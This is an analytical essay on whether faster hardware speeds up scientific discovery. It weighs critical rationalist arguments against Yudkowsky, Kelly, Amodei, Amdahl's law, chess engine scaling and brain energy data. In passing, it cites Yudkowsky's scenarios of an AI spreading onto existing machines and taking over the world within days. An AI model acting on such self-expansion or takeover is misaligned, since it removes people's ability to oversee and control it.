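# Does faster hardware speed up discovery?

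## The claim that hardware speed does not set the pace of discovery

Engineers keep building faster computers, but discovery may not speed up at the same rate. Hardware speed means the number of elementary operations that a brain or computer performs per second. Knowledge creation means producing ideas that solve a problem and survive criticism or testing. If researchers are mostly short of something other than computation, hardware speed could rise a great deal while knowledge creation barely increases.

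This question matters to people who forecast the course of AI. If discovery speeds up in proportion to thinking speed, a machine that thinks as well as a good scientist, but 100 times faster, would do a century of research in a year, and some of that research could go into building its successor. If faster thinking does not speed up discovery, the same machine would spend most of the year waiting for results or repeating its mistakes more quickly.

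Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the classic case that faster hardware speeds up discovery in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He argues that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection, which tries things out in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals.

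*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves part of a September 1998 argument about Vinge's forecast on an email list for technology enthusiasts. The economist Robin Hanson read Vinge as saying that progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and saw two problems. First, progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that many things affect progress, and that the computers of 1998 might still be too weak for their effect to show in the figures. Hanson accepted that computers would make some difference, but wanted a reason to expect a fairly direct relationship, since Vinge's very rapid growth depends on one. Hanson's point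 about computers concerned tools that people use, so it is rather weak evidence about machines that do the thinking themselves.

### The 2017 post and its four claims

A more philosophical version of the objection appeared on 6 December 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. A writer using the name Fallibilist posted *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and in a short passage called "Becoming Smarter" took up the argument that AIs will outpace people because their hardware is faster. The answer runs together four claims:

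1. There is no direct connection between hardware speed and the speed of knowledge creation.
2. People do not use the computing resources of their brains to the full, so those resources are not the bottleneck (the input or step whose scarcity sets the pace of the whole process). The same will go for AIs.
3. How fast someone creates knowledge depends on what else that person knows.
4. Some ideas block other ideas.

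One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Hardly anyone disputes that new knowledge builds on old, and a person who believes this can also believe that a faster brain would build more quickly. The claim about spare capacity is a factual claim about brains, on which neuroscientists have evidence, and it could be false even if the claim about blocking ideas is true.

Fallibilist set out to summarise a view and cites no measurements. The post gives no figure or experiment to support its claim about unused brain capacity. One commenter found it odd that evolution would build an organ that uses so many resources and then leave part of it idle even when its owner's life was in danger. The post was poorly received in general. GreaterWrong (2017), a site that mirrors the forum, shows it with a score of 0 and 67 comments.

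### Guessing, criticism and universality

Critical rationalism is Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows by guessing ideas and eliminating errors through criticism. Someone with a problem guesses at a solution, looks for errors in it by argument as much as by experiment, and uses what they find to guess again. The criticisms are open to criticism too. This process never reaches certainty. People also can't derive a theory from observations alone, because they already need an idea to know what to observe. In the comments, Fallibilist defines knowledge as information that solves a problem, and accepts such information as long as it has no known criticisms.

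This is probably part of why critical rationalists are unimpressed by fast processors. A mind without a good guess cannot make up for it by going through its data faster. But guessing and criticising are also computations, and they take time. Fallibilist likens the process to biological evolution, in which a population with shorter generations evolves faster, other things being equal. So Popper's theory alone gives no reason to think that a mind that guesses and criticises 100 times as often would learn no more. That conclusion needs the extra claims about spare capacity and blocking ideas.

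The other half of the background is universality. Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, often points out that even the chip in a washing machine is universal. He did so in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by Joseph Walker. Deutsch extends the idea from programs to explanations, arguing that a person can, in principle, understand anything that anyone can understand. On this view, an AI might be quicker than people or remember more, but it could not have ideas that people could never understand. Fallibilist goes further and holds that a mind can create either any knowledge or essentially none.

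Fallibilist presents this view as one that Deutsch shares, but the two differ on speed. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) accepts that speed and memory limit what a brain can think, and adds that technology can equalise both. He considers the worry about AIs on ever better hardware a fallacy, because the same technology will accelerate human thought. His answer works only if faster hardware helps thinking. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gives the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, as an example of a limit of speed. Many cases of it would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve.

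Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily. This seems a fair worry, since "can be equalised" includes no date, and an AI that runs faster than people keeps its lead until then. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) makes a similar point in the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*. If being a universal explainer protected humanity from defeat by machines, he says, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. His correspondent objected that Deutsch never claimed any such protection. The comparison is still useful, because universality concerns what a mind can eventually reach, while timed chess and research races also depend on how quickly it gets there.

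### Serial speed and parallel capacity

"Faster hardware" can mean higher serial speed, which is how quickly dependent steps can follow one another, or greater parallel capacity, which is how many independent steps can run at once. Brains have low serial speed but high parallel capacity, because neurons are slow but very numerous. A comment under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes an estimate that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers but wastes very little of its circuitry, because its slow pace lets it make full use of an enormous memory.

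The distinction matters for a rule of thumb from Elliot Temple, another critical rationalist, which a reader quoted to Häggström. Temple reckons that an AI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a human brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people working on something. This is about right for work that can be divided, such as reading 1,000 papers in a day. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, a processor with 1,000 times the serial speed can do in a day what takes one person 1,000 days, while 1,000 people cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects rapid AI progress, treats this serial causal depth as a separate source of advantage in *New report*, the announcement of a paper on the subject. Even so, a critical rationalist who accepts Temple's rule has already granted that processing power contributes to discovery, because 1,000 extra researchers are a large addition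 to any field.

This is also a problem for the claim about spare capacity. If large parts of the brain sit idle while a person works on a problem, they are unused parallel capacity. The chain of thought could still be moving as fast as neurons allow, with each step waiting for the last, and a brain with faster neurons would then finish sooner. The closest Deutsch comes to making this claim has the same gap. He told Patel that people do not fully use their memory space or their specialised brain modules, and gave the example that he had no use for his piano-playing ability during the interview. This is a remark about storage. He also said that hardware explains differences between people only where there is a brain defect or where someone uses up the "allocation of memory, speed, or whatever", which suggests that he thinks most people have speed to spare. But it is hard to see what spare speed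 would be for someone who is still working through an argument and wants to finish it.

### A strong reading and a weak one

The phrase "no direct connection" could mean that speed makes no difference to how fast a mind creates knowledge. It could also mean, more weakly, that speed helps but is rarely the limiting factor, so more of it usually helps little. Fallibilist seems to switch between these claims. "No direct connection" sounds like the stronger one, but Fallibilist later writes in the post that AIs will get smarter faster through better philosophy and "not primarily through hardware upgrades", which is the weaker one.

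If the strong reading is true, extra computation should not change the output of new ideas in any field, including mathematics, as long as the thinker's knowledge stays the same. One clear exception would refute it. A person whose brain ran 1,000 times slower would get through about 29 days' worth of thought in an 80-year life, and nobody expects that person to discover as much as other people do. So the strong reading can hold only above some threshold speed, and its defenders have to explain why human brains are already above it.

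If the weak reading is true, the effect of speed should vary from field to field, and some arithmetic that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law gives its size. Let thinking take up a share *f* of the time that a project needs, and let thinking become *k* times faster while everything else stays as it was. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *k* becomes. Take a ten-year project with four years of thinking and six of waiting for experiments. With a mind 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks and the project still takes a little over six years. Now take a project in pure mathematics that is 99 percent thinking. The same mind finishes it about 50 times sooner. The weak reading is therefore compatible with very fast progress in some places and hardly any change in others. The formula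 does leave out one thing, which is that a faster thinker may find a way to need fewer experiments.

Most of the well-known sceptics hold something like the weak reading. Hanson did in 1998, since he allowed computers some effect. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), who does not argue from Popper, lists among his "heresies" about superhuman AI that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Even Vinge partly agrees with the sceptics. He calls a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", and asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of experience. Presumably it would not, but the machines in dispute are supposed to think at least as well as people from the start, so the dog example is weak evidence about what they would gain from the same amount of time.

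### What else might hold research up

Critical rationalists most often name prior knowledge, rather than speed, as the scarce input. In the Walker conversation, Deutsch imagines asking somebody in 1900 what knowledge would supply as much electricity as people wanted in the year 2000. Nobody would have said the properties of the uranium atom, which physicists had barely begun to explore. A machine in 1900 that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power, however fast it ran. The example is a good one, but people had to guess, test and calculate to learn about uranium. If faster thinking shortens that work, prior knowledge depends partly on speed.

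Ideas that block progress are harder to overcome with speed. Deutsch's main example is the static meme, an idea that passes from person to person and survives by disabling its holders' ability to criticise it. He uses it to explain why early humans made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, although their brains were capable of creative thought. Evolution favours memes that people copy faithfully, and faithful copying requires people to suppress attempted improvements. On this account, children creative enough to learn a language grew up psychologically unable to depart from tradition. Deutsch grants that larger populations make faster progress, but thinks population has never been the biggest factor, and contrasts ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time.

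If he is right, much the same kind of brain produced almost nothing in one culture and modern science in another, so hardware can't explain the difference. But he infers the suppression largely from the absence of progress, and the case shows only that good hardware is not enough. It doesn't show how much a mind free of that suppression would gain from better hardware.

Experiments take time, however fast the hardware is. In the conversation with Walker, Pinker gives the example of randomised clinical trials. A machine cannot determine whether a treatment works until patients have taken it and doctors have seen what happens. He concludes that knowledge will be the "rate limiting step". Deutsch agrees, and applies the point to the idea that AIs will race ahead by improving their own hardware, since that also requires experiments. He adds that the faster AI gets, the more he likes it.

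Checking can also limit the pace of discovery. If a machine produces proofs, designs and drug candidates faster than people can examine them, and people refuse to rely on anything they have not examined, then progress can be no faster than the checking. How much this matters depends on what is being checked. A computer can check a proof in a formal language by itself, but checking that a drug is safe requires observing patients.

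Some problems do need computation. A commenter under Fallibilist's post proposed a chess match in which both sides would run the same source code under tournament time limits. One side would use the machines that had just run AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play at championship level, and the other would use a 486, a personal computer chip from 1989. The side with the faster machines would clearly win. Fallibilist would not count the result, because he holds that such programs create no knowledge and that their programmers supplied the creativity. Yet a strong move that no one has played before looks much like information that solves a problem. To deny that the move is knowledge, a critical rationalist needs a further test that distinguishes finding a move from having an idea.

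## Arguments about what a faster thinker could achieve

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the most detailed argument that speed matters, though Yudkowsky ended up doubting that better hardware would supply it. He starts from the fact that people can now do things that nobody in the eleventh century imagined. The obvious explanation is that a thousand years passed, which gave events time to happen one after another. Discovery needs that time because discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and passed on the news. Yudkowsky calls this room for successive events serial causal depth.

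More people are a poor substitute for faster thinking. Intel, the chip maker, did not double its research staff to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, though it could have afforded to. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that its researchers could make only after the current ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries from outside the company. The steps would still depend on one another, but faster researchers at Intel would not speed up the steps taken elsewhere.

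Yudkowsky thinks science as a whole behaves in the same way, so that an extra decade does more for a field than extra scientists. In his view, science changed no more in relative terms between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had vastly more scientists. He admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance. There are several possible explanations for this pattern, and the effect of faster thinking depends on which is right. Faster scientists would succeed where more scientists did not if discoveries have to come in sequence, but they would run into the same difficulty if the remaining problems are simply harder. Yudkowsky mostly blames scientific bureaucracy, and thinks a single large AI might escape it.

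Computers can perform far more steps in sequence than human neurons can. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, which allows fewer than nine million sequential steps a day. An ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about 100 trillion. A nonstop conversation with one statement every five seconds would take 150,000 years to reach a hundredth of that number. But multiplying two numbers is a much smaller step than making a statement, and Yudkowsky also expects that a machine designed by people would at first need a needlessly long chain of operations for each thought. The ratio of steps, about ten million to one, is therefore probably a large overestimate of how much faster such a machine would think.

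### What the equipment does at night

Yudkowsky concludes that most areas of research are limited by how fast their researchers think, because most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the scarce input, somebody would keep them running. Astronomy and high-energy physics are exceptions. Researchers in those fields schedule every minute on their apparatus and would never switch it off so that the staff could sleep. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he says, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Pure mathematics is the opposite extreme. In 2013 the thinking speed of mathematicians was almost the only limit on progress, because computers seldom helped (AI has since changed that).

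A lab that closes at night is a clever but imperfect test of the effect of thinking speed. The lab loses some of its researchers' waking hours, but they spend many of those hours moving liquids between tubes, repairing equipment and sitting in meetings. A faster brain would not make their hands move faster. Some experiments also continue while the lab is closed, such as those that grow cells in an incubator.

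In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer recalls work that fits Yudkowsky's picture fairly well. Early in his career, he helped develop catheters that measure oxygen in the blood. He took about a day to design an experiment, an hour to run it, and another day to analyse the data and write up the results, so the equipment was mostly idle. He often spent a further day looking for his boss to discuss the results.

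### How much the waiting costs

Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much a whole project can speed up when only the thinking gets faster. *The 20x Ceiling*, by a blogger who writes as "just a tourist", traces the law to 1967, when the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors cannot speed up the parts of a program that have to run in sequence. Amdahl was concerned with parallel capacity. A mind with higher serial speed would also get through its sequential thoughts faster, but it could not speed up the parts of a project that don't consist of thinking. The table shows how many times faster the whole project would go.

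| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Unlimited thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, a thinker 100 times faster would slightly less than double its pace. In Meyer's case, with two eight-hour days of thought and one hour of equipment use, thinking takes up about 94 percent of the time, so the same thinker would finish such experiments almost 15 times as fast. Including the eight hours spent looking for the boss reduces the speedup to 2.7 times.

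People who use the law to argue against fast progress tend to assume that AI speeds up only a small share of the work. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, assumes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a research project, so doing both 100 times faster saves less than 5 percent of the time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, assumes that AI speeds up 40 percent of the work by a factor of 90, which makes the whole project about 1.65 times as fast. Both calculations are correct, but designing experiments, analysing data and answering reviewers are also thinking, so a machine that took over all of a scientist's mental work would speed up much more than Blekhman's 5 percent. People who expect rapid progress also don't accept that the time spent waiting is fixed.

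### Experiments that keep their own pace

The best-known argument that discovery involves fixed waiting times is Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism*, posted on his blog The Technium in late 2008. Kelly uses the word for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind can solve problems just by thinking about them. He had in mind forecasts in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding within hours, orders proteins by courier and has a working nanomachine a few days later. Kelly himself expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears.

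His reason is that the necessary data don't exist yet. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have written. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Simulations run faster, but researchers have to test them against real cells at the cells' pace. In physics, he says, people 1,000 times smarter than the best physicists would learn nothing new without a collider.

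That last claim is too strong, since Einstein arrived at special relativity in 1905 by rethinking physics that others already knew, without any new machine. Kelly's conclusion is milder than his slogans. He hopes that a superhuman AI will speed up discovery significantly, and expects it to ask questions that no human would ask, but he rejects the idea that it would transform the world overnight.

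*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, lists four ways an AI could shorten the wait: run each experiment faster, use less material, run many experiments at once and choose better ones. Drug researchers already do some of this. One robotic system tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

Running experiments in parallel saves time but can require many more tests. Suppose a chemist has to settle three design choices with ten options each, and every round of tests takes a week. Testing one choice at a time takes 30 tests and three weeks, because each round starts from the best option found in the previous one. Testing every combination at once takes 1,000 tests and one week, which a robot could manage. With six choices, testing one at a time takes 60 tests and six weeks, while testing every combination at once takes a million tests. Parallel experiments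 also can't shorten the wait for an effect that takes time to appear. To find out whether a treatment prevents disease ten years later, doctors have to wait ten years or find a reliable sign that appears sooner.

*Think Twice* also argues that people often fail to draw conclusions that their evidence already allows. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight of one was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes and telescopes are much more recent. This is a good answer to Kelly, since the balloon wasn't delayed by a missing experiment. But the example also fits poorly with the view that faster thinking would speed up discovery. Many millions of people had well over a thousand years to think of a balloon, so a lack of thinking time is unlikely to have been the problem either.

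### Amodei's list of limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tries to estimate how far such limits would hold back a very capable machine. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that more intelligence may do little for a task that is short of something else, just as hiring pilots does nothing for an air force that has run out of planes. Borrowing from economics, he calls the benefit of a little more intelligence its marginal return. The economist Benjamin Jones has since used the phrase in a framework that links tests of AI ability to the fields where AI could speed up progress.

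Amodei names five limits:

- Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone slow projects down.
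- Physical laws set absolute limits, for instance on how densely engineers can pack transistors.

Amodei himself points out that many of these limits can hold at first but be overcome later. Researchers could replace a slow animal experiment with one on cells in a dish, or build a bigger accelerator. They could also make drugs that are easier to test. Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect the benefit. This is consistent with standard statistics. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He offers no way around chaos or physical law, although engineers can often choose a design whose behaviour is easy to predict.

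Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and a small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each. Amodei thinks this suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. He also points to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

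He stops at a tenfold speed-up because some steps have to wait for others and experiments take time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. The average rate is about the same in both cases, so he doubts the fast start. The first rounds of experiments cause an unavoidable delay, after which many projects can proceed in parallel.

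These numbers are guesses, as Amodei says, and they don't isolate the effect of speed, because his imagined AI is also smarter than people and exists in millions of copies. The CRISPR story suggests that biologists lacked an idea, but it doesn't show whether they would have had it sooner with faster brains or only if they had known something different.

Yudkowsky had already discussed similar questions, and he adds a reason why instruments are slow today. Nobody can speed up researchers' brains, so there has been little to gain from instruments that work faster than researchers can think. If thinking became fast, people would invest in faster instruments. But building an instrument takes longer than rewriting a program, so instruments could still slow down a fast AI for some time.

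Yudkowsky suggested that if a machine could work out the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon afterwards. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since predicted protein structures so well that its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the nanotechnology has not followed. This is an imperfect test of his suggestion, because he was thinking of a superintelligence and AlphaFold is a narrow tool that learned from structures experimenters had measured over decades. Still, the case suggests that when computation solves one step, the next can depend on laboratory work.

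### Faster machines and better algorithms

After making the case for speed, Yudkowsky concludes that hardware speed will probably not be a key continuing factor in an AI's self-improvement. At 17 he asked what would happen once computers did the research while computing speeds kept doubling every 18 months. By 2013 he had changed his mind. The serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004, and new chips require new factories. He expected an AI to gain more by improving its algorithms or spreading onto existing machines.

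Yudkowsky's doubts about further gains from new chips support the critical rationalists less than they might seem to. He still expects very fast thinking to arrive at some point, because existing processors are already so fast compared with neurons. He pictures a fast AI as an entire civilisation in a locked box with a slow internet connection. He jokes that if such an AI took over the world in four days, it might complain of having waited 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive.

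A simple search problem shows how a better algorithm can beat a faster machine. Suppose each step offers ten options, and the solver can judge only complete sequences. There are a million sequences of six steps, so a solver that can make a million evaluations can search to depth 6. A machine 1,000 times faster can make a billion evaluations in the same time and reach depth 9. At the original speed, a solver with knowledge that rules out all but two options at each step can reach about depth 20, because 2^20 is just over a million. Without that knowledge, it would have to run 100 trillion times faster to search that deep.

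Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic view based on this kind of arithmetic, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". If most search spaces grow exponentially, each further gain requires many times more computation than the last. Millions of copies of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one copy. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each new improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He calls his short version of this reply "incredibly oversimplified". The reply also concerns better brains in general, so it provides little evidence about faster ones.

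Speed still helps in the search example. Once the solver has only two options per step, a thousandfold speed-up takes it ten steps deeper instead of three, so the better-informed solver gains more from a fast machine. If the solver learned which options to drop by trying many of them and noting the failures, a faster machine would also have let it learn this sooner.

Knowledge can also mislead. Suppose there is one right sequence, and the rule for dropping options keeps the right one 95 percent of the time at each step. Over 20 steps, the chance of keeping the right option every time is only 36 percent. Otherwise, the solver will not find the answer among the remaining options, however fast it searches. An idea that blocks other ideas would have roughly this effect on a search, and the 2017 post's case against hardware is most convincing here. A faster machine would have time to check the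 rejected options, but there would be no reason to check them unless the rule was in doubt.

### One chess program on two machines

A commenter on the 2017 post proposed a match between a program on a fast machine and the same program on a slow one. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by a writer using the name hippke, gives figures for chess, which hippke discussed again in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, was rated about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. Hippke estimated that on a 486 from 1994 it would be about as strong as Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whose rating peaked at about 2,850. By the standard rating formula, the modern machine should take about 91 percent of the points against the 1997 one and 96 percent against the 486.

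Even if Fallibilist is right that the programmers supplied all the creativity, they supplied the same amount to both sides, so only the difference in hardware can explain why one side wins. This result contradicts the strong reading of "no direct connection" unless good chess moves don't count as knowledge.

In the comments under *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, defenders of the post wanted to see a program succeed in very different fields, such as chemistry, poetry and knitting, before they would agree that it created knowledge. They argued that AlphaZero's method of playing against itself works for chess but not for poetry, and that it was the programmers who knew this. Success across fields may be a fair test of whether a program has a general mind. But a general mind also has to work out what follows from its guesses, and that work looks a lot like what a chess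 program does. For example, a physicist with a new theory has to calculate its predictions before anyone can test them by experiment.

Another commenter offered a harder case, a robot scientist that formed hypotheses about yeast, designed experiments that could refute them and ran the experiments in an automated laboratory. It rediscovered some known biology, and later versions made new discoveries about several genes. This process comes very close to Popper's guessing and criticism. A faster computer would have produced the hypotheses sooner, but the experiments on yeast would have taken just as long.

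The chess figures also support the view that knowledge matters more than hardware. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997, but a 486 running the later program could have matched him. By hippke's estimate, better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying computing power by between 100 and 1,000. Kasparov examined about two moves a second, by Yudkowsky's account, and competed well against a machine that examined at least 100 million times as many only because he knew which moves to ignore. The writer Gwern lists a similar result for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, where new software on old computers beat old software on new ones.

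Extra speed can also stop helping. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer chess forum, Blass says that doubling a program's speed used to add about 70 rating points, enough to score about 60 percent against the slower copy, but adds almost nothing for today's top programs. He suspects that draws are part of the reason, since he expects larger gains in a version of chess without them. Chess programs may be getting close to perfect play, which extra speed can't improve. Research has no obvious limit of this kind, so the chess example is weak evidence that speed would stop mattering there too.

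### What universality implies about speed

The argument from universality is meant to apply to any field, but universality alone cannot show that speed makes no difference, because a universal machine that runs a million times slower than another is still universal.

Deutsch therefore has to rely on his further claim that people can add hardware too. The 2017 post makes the same point by noting that people already extend their minds with pencil, paper and computers.

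Tools of that sort would still leave people slower than a faster AI. Suppose a mathematician hands 90 percent of her work to a computer that does it instantly. By Amdahl's law she becomes at most ten times as fast, because she still does the remaining tenth at the speed of her neurons. To keep up with an AI that takes every step 100 times faster, she would need a technology that speeds up her own thinking, and nobody has one yet. So "no direct connection" does not follow from what Deutsch grants. If he is right about the technology, it follows only that people need not stay behind forever.

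Yudkowsky objects that universality also fails to give a mind the right concepts. Some people try and fail to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. Yudkowsky's crude figure for the brain is 10 million billion operations per second, so at one operation a second, simulating a single second of von Neumann's thought would take more than 300 million years. At the end, the person still would not understand linear algebra, because their own brain would contain no representations suited to it.

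Deutsch would probably reply that this person lacks software. He told Patel about an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will. Deutsch says the man has the hardware to learn it but doesn't want the language enough to go through the process. Deutsch argues separately that people can grasp any explanation, so the paper tape example does not refute him, but it does show that being able to run any program is not enough for understanding. Whether everyone who fails at linear algebra could succeed with different ideas and more motivation is a factual question that the thought experiment can't settle.

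The paper tape example doesn't support the case for speed either. If the person wrote a billion times faster, they would understand no more linear algebra than before. Like the solver with ten options at every step, a mind without suitable concepts can eventually reach any depth, but each increase in speed gets it only a little further.

Yudkowsky accepts something close to the post's claim about spare capacity. He writes that people don't use all of their brain when they consider a scientific problem, and that they are far worse at multiplying numbers than the raw power of their neurons would suggest. But he concludes, contrary to Fallibilist, that if human brains waste so much of their capacity, a machine that wasted less could overtake them on fairly modest hardware.

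## Measurements of how much of its capacity the human brain uses

Fallibilist and Yudkowsky claim that people leave much of their brains' capacity unused. Whether they are right depends on what "unused" means. It could mean that some of the brain's tissue is idle, or that all of it is working but neurons fire well below their maximum rate. It could also mean that people have knowledge they don't need at the moment, or that they spend most of their waking hours on something other than the problem.

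### The 10 percent myth

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews measurements of how the brain consumes glucose, its main fuel, and reports that every region is active. This contradicts the popular myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, because unused regions would consume very little fuel. Brain damage is further evidence against the myth. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) notes that even a small stroke in the visual cortex, the area that analyses signals from the eyes, can leave someone blind in part of the visual field. If most of the brain were idle, people could lose large parts of it without noticing, and spare tissue that could take over the work would prevent such blindness.

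So no large region of a healthy brain is idle. But an active region may be operating below its capacity, and its activity may not contribute to the problem the person is trying to solve.

### Why most neurons are quiet

The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but accounts for 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. In early childhood, its share of that energy reaches about half. Neurons use part of this energy to send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. After each spike, cells have to pump charged atoms back across their membranes, which takes a lot of energy.

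In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), Attwell and Laughlin estimated these costs for rodents. They predicted that an energy-efficient brain would have at most 15 percent of its neurons active at the same time. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted their figures to the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He counted energy in molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel, and reasoned as follows:

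1. The cortex consumes about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute.
2. After other running costs, about 3.9 × 10^20 of these are left to restore the neurons after spikes.
3. Each spike uses up about 2.2 × 10^9 of them, so the cortex can afford about 3 billion spikes a second.
4. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average neuron can fire only 0.16 times a second, or once every six seconds.

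Lennie treated 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. At that rate, the energy supply allows only one neuron in 312 to send a strong signal at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

The exact average firing rate is uncertain. When Lennie chose extreme values that all made spikes seem to use less energy, the estimated average rose to 0.94 spikes a second. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives an average of 4. Recordings may overstate the average because, as Lennie notes, electrodes find active neurons more easily than quiet ones. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) concludes from Lennie's analysis that the average is unlikely to be much above one. Even an average of 4 would allow only about one neuron in 12 to send a strong signal at any one time.

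Neurons could in theory fire up to 500 times a second, but nearly all of them fire far less often. People can't use the spare capacity because they can't supply the energy. Lennie estimates that an average of 13 spikes a second per neuron would require more energy than the whole body normally uses.

Firing more often would also send less information per spike, since silent neurons are part of the message too. If exactly three neurons in a group of 100 fire, there are 161,700 possible patterns, enough to convey about 17 bits of information, or nearly 6 bits per spike. If 50 fire, the patterns can convey about 96 bits, but that is only about 2 bits per spike. If all 100 always fire, there is only one pattern, so it conveys no information. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that brains evolved to send as much information as possible per unit of energy, which favours rates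 below 10 spikes a second.

This sort of unused capacity is weak evidence that hardware doesn't matter. If a limited energy supply keeps neurons quiet, that is a hardware limit, and a machine with a better power supply need not have it. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about 17 watts, compared with roughly 2 million watts for a large computing cluster. The brain is efficient partly because its neurons do less at any one time than they could.

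### The energy cost of hard thinking

The brain uses only about 5 percent more energy when a person concentrates on a task than when they rest, according to Jamadar and colleagues. Since the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, concentrating adds about 1 percent to the body's total. Most of the increase comes when a person starts a task, and making the task harder adds little.

Energy use changes more in individual regions than in the brain as a whole. Lennie cites measurements in which the visual cortex used about 50 percent more glucose when people looked at a rich, flickering pattern than when they saw little or nothing. Meanwhile, activity falls in the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people daydream or remember. So the brain supplies part of the energy for a task by shifting it from other regions.

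The 5 percent figure measures how much extra fuel a hard mental task requires. It doesn't measure how much of the brain's computing capacity the task uses, or how much faster the person could have finished it. Even at rest, the brain regulates the body, strengthens memories and follows wandering thoughts. It also keeps its neurons ready to respond, and Jamadar and colleagues cite modelling work that suggests a much quieter brain would be slow to start a new task.

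### Spare memory and spare time

Deutsch made his remark to Patel about unused memory while guessing that an ape's brain, which has much less memory than a human's, could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron.

Zheng and Meister's figures suggest that he is right about memory. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each can store 5 bits, they can hold roughly 50 terabytes in total. By their estimate, a person who took in information at top speed, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most about 0.8 gigabytes. On these numbers, the brain has about 10,000 times as much storage as it needs. However, Zheng and Meister call the 50 terabytes a vast overestimate, and the brain may need a lot of redundancy to learn at all.

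Spare memory doesn't speed up reasoning. A mathematician with room to learn ten more languages won't finish a proof any sooner because of it. Unused knowledge isn't wasted either, since people store facts so that they don't have to think about them until they become relevant.

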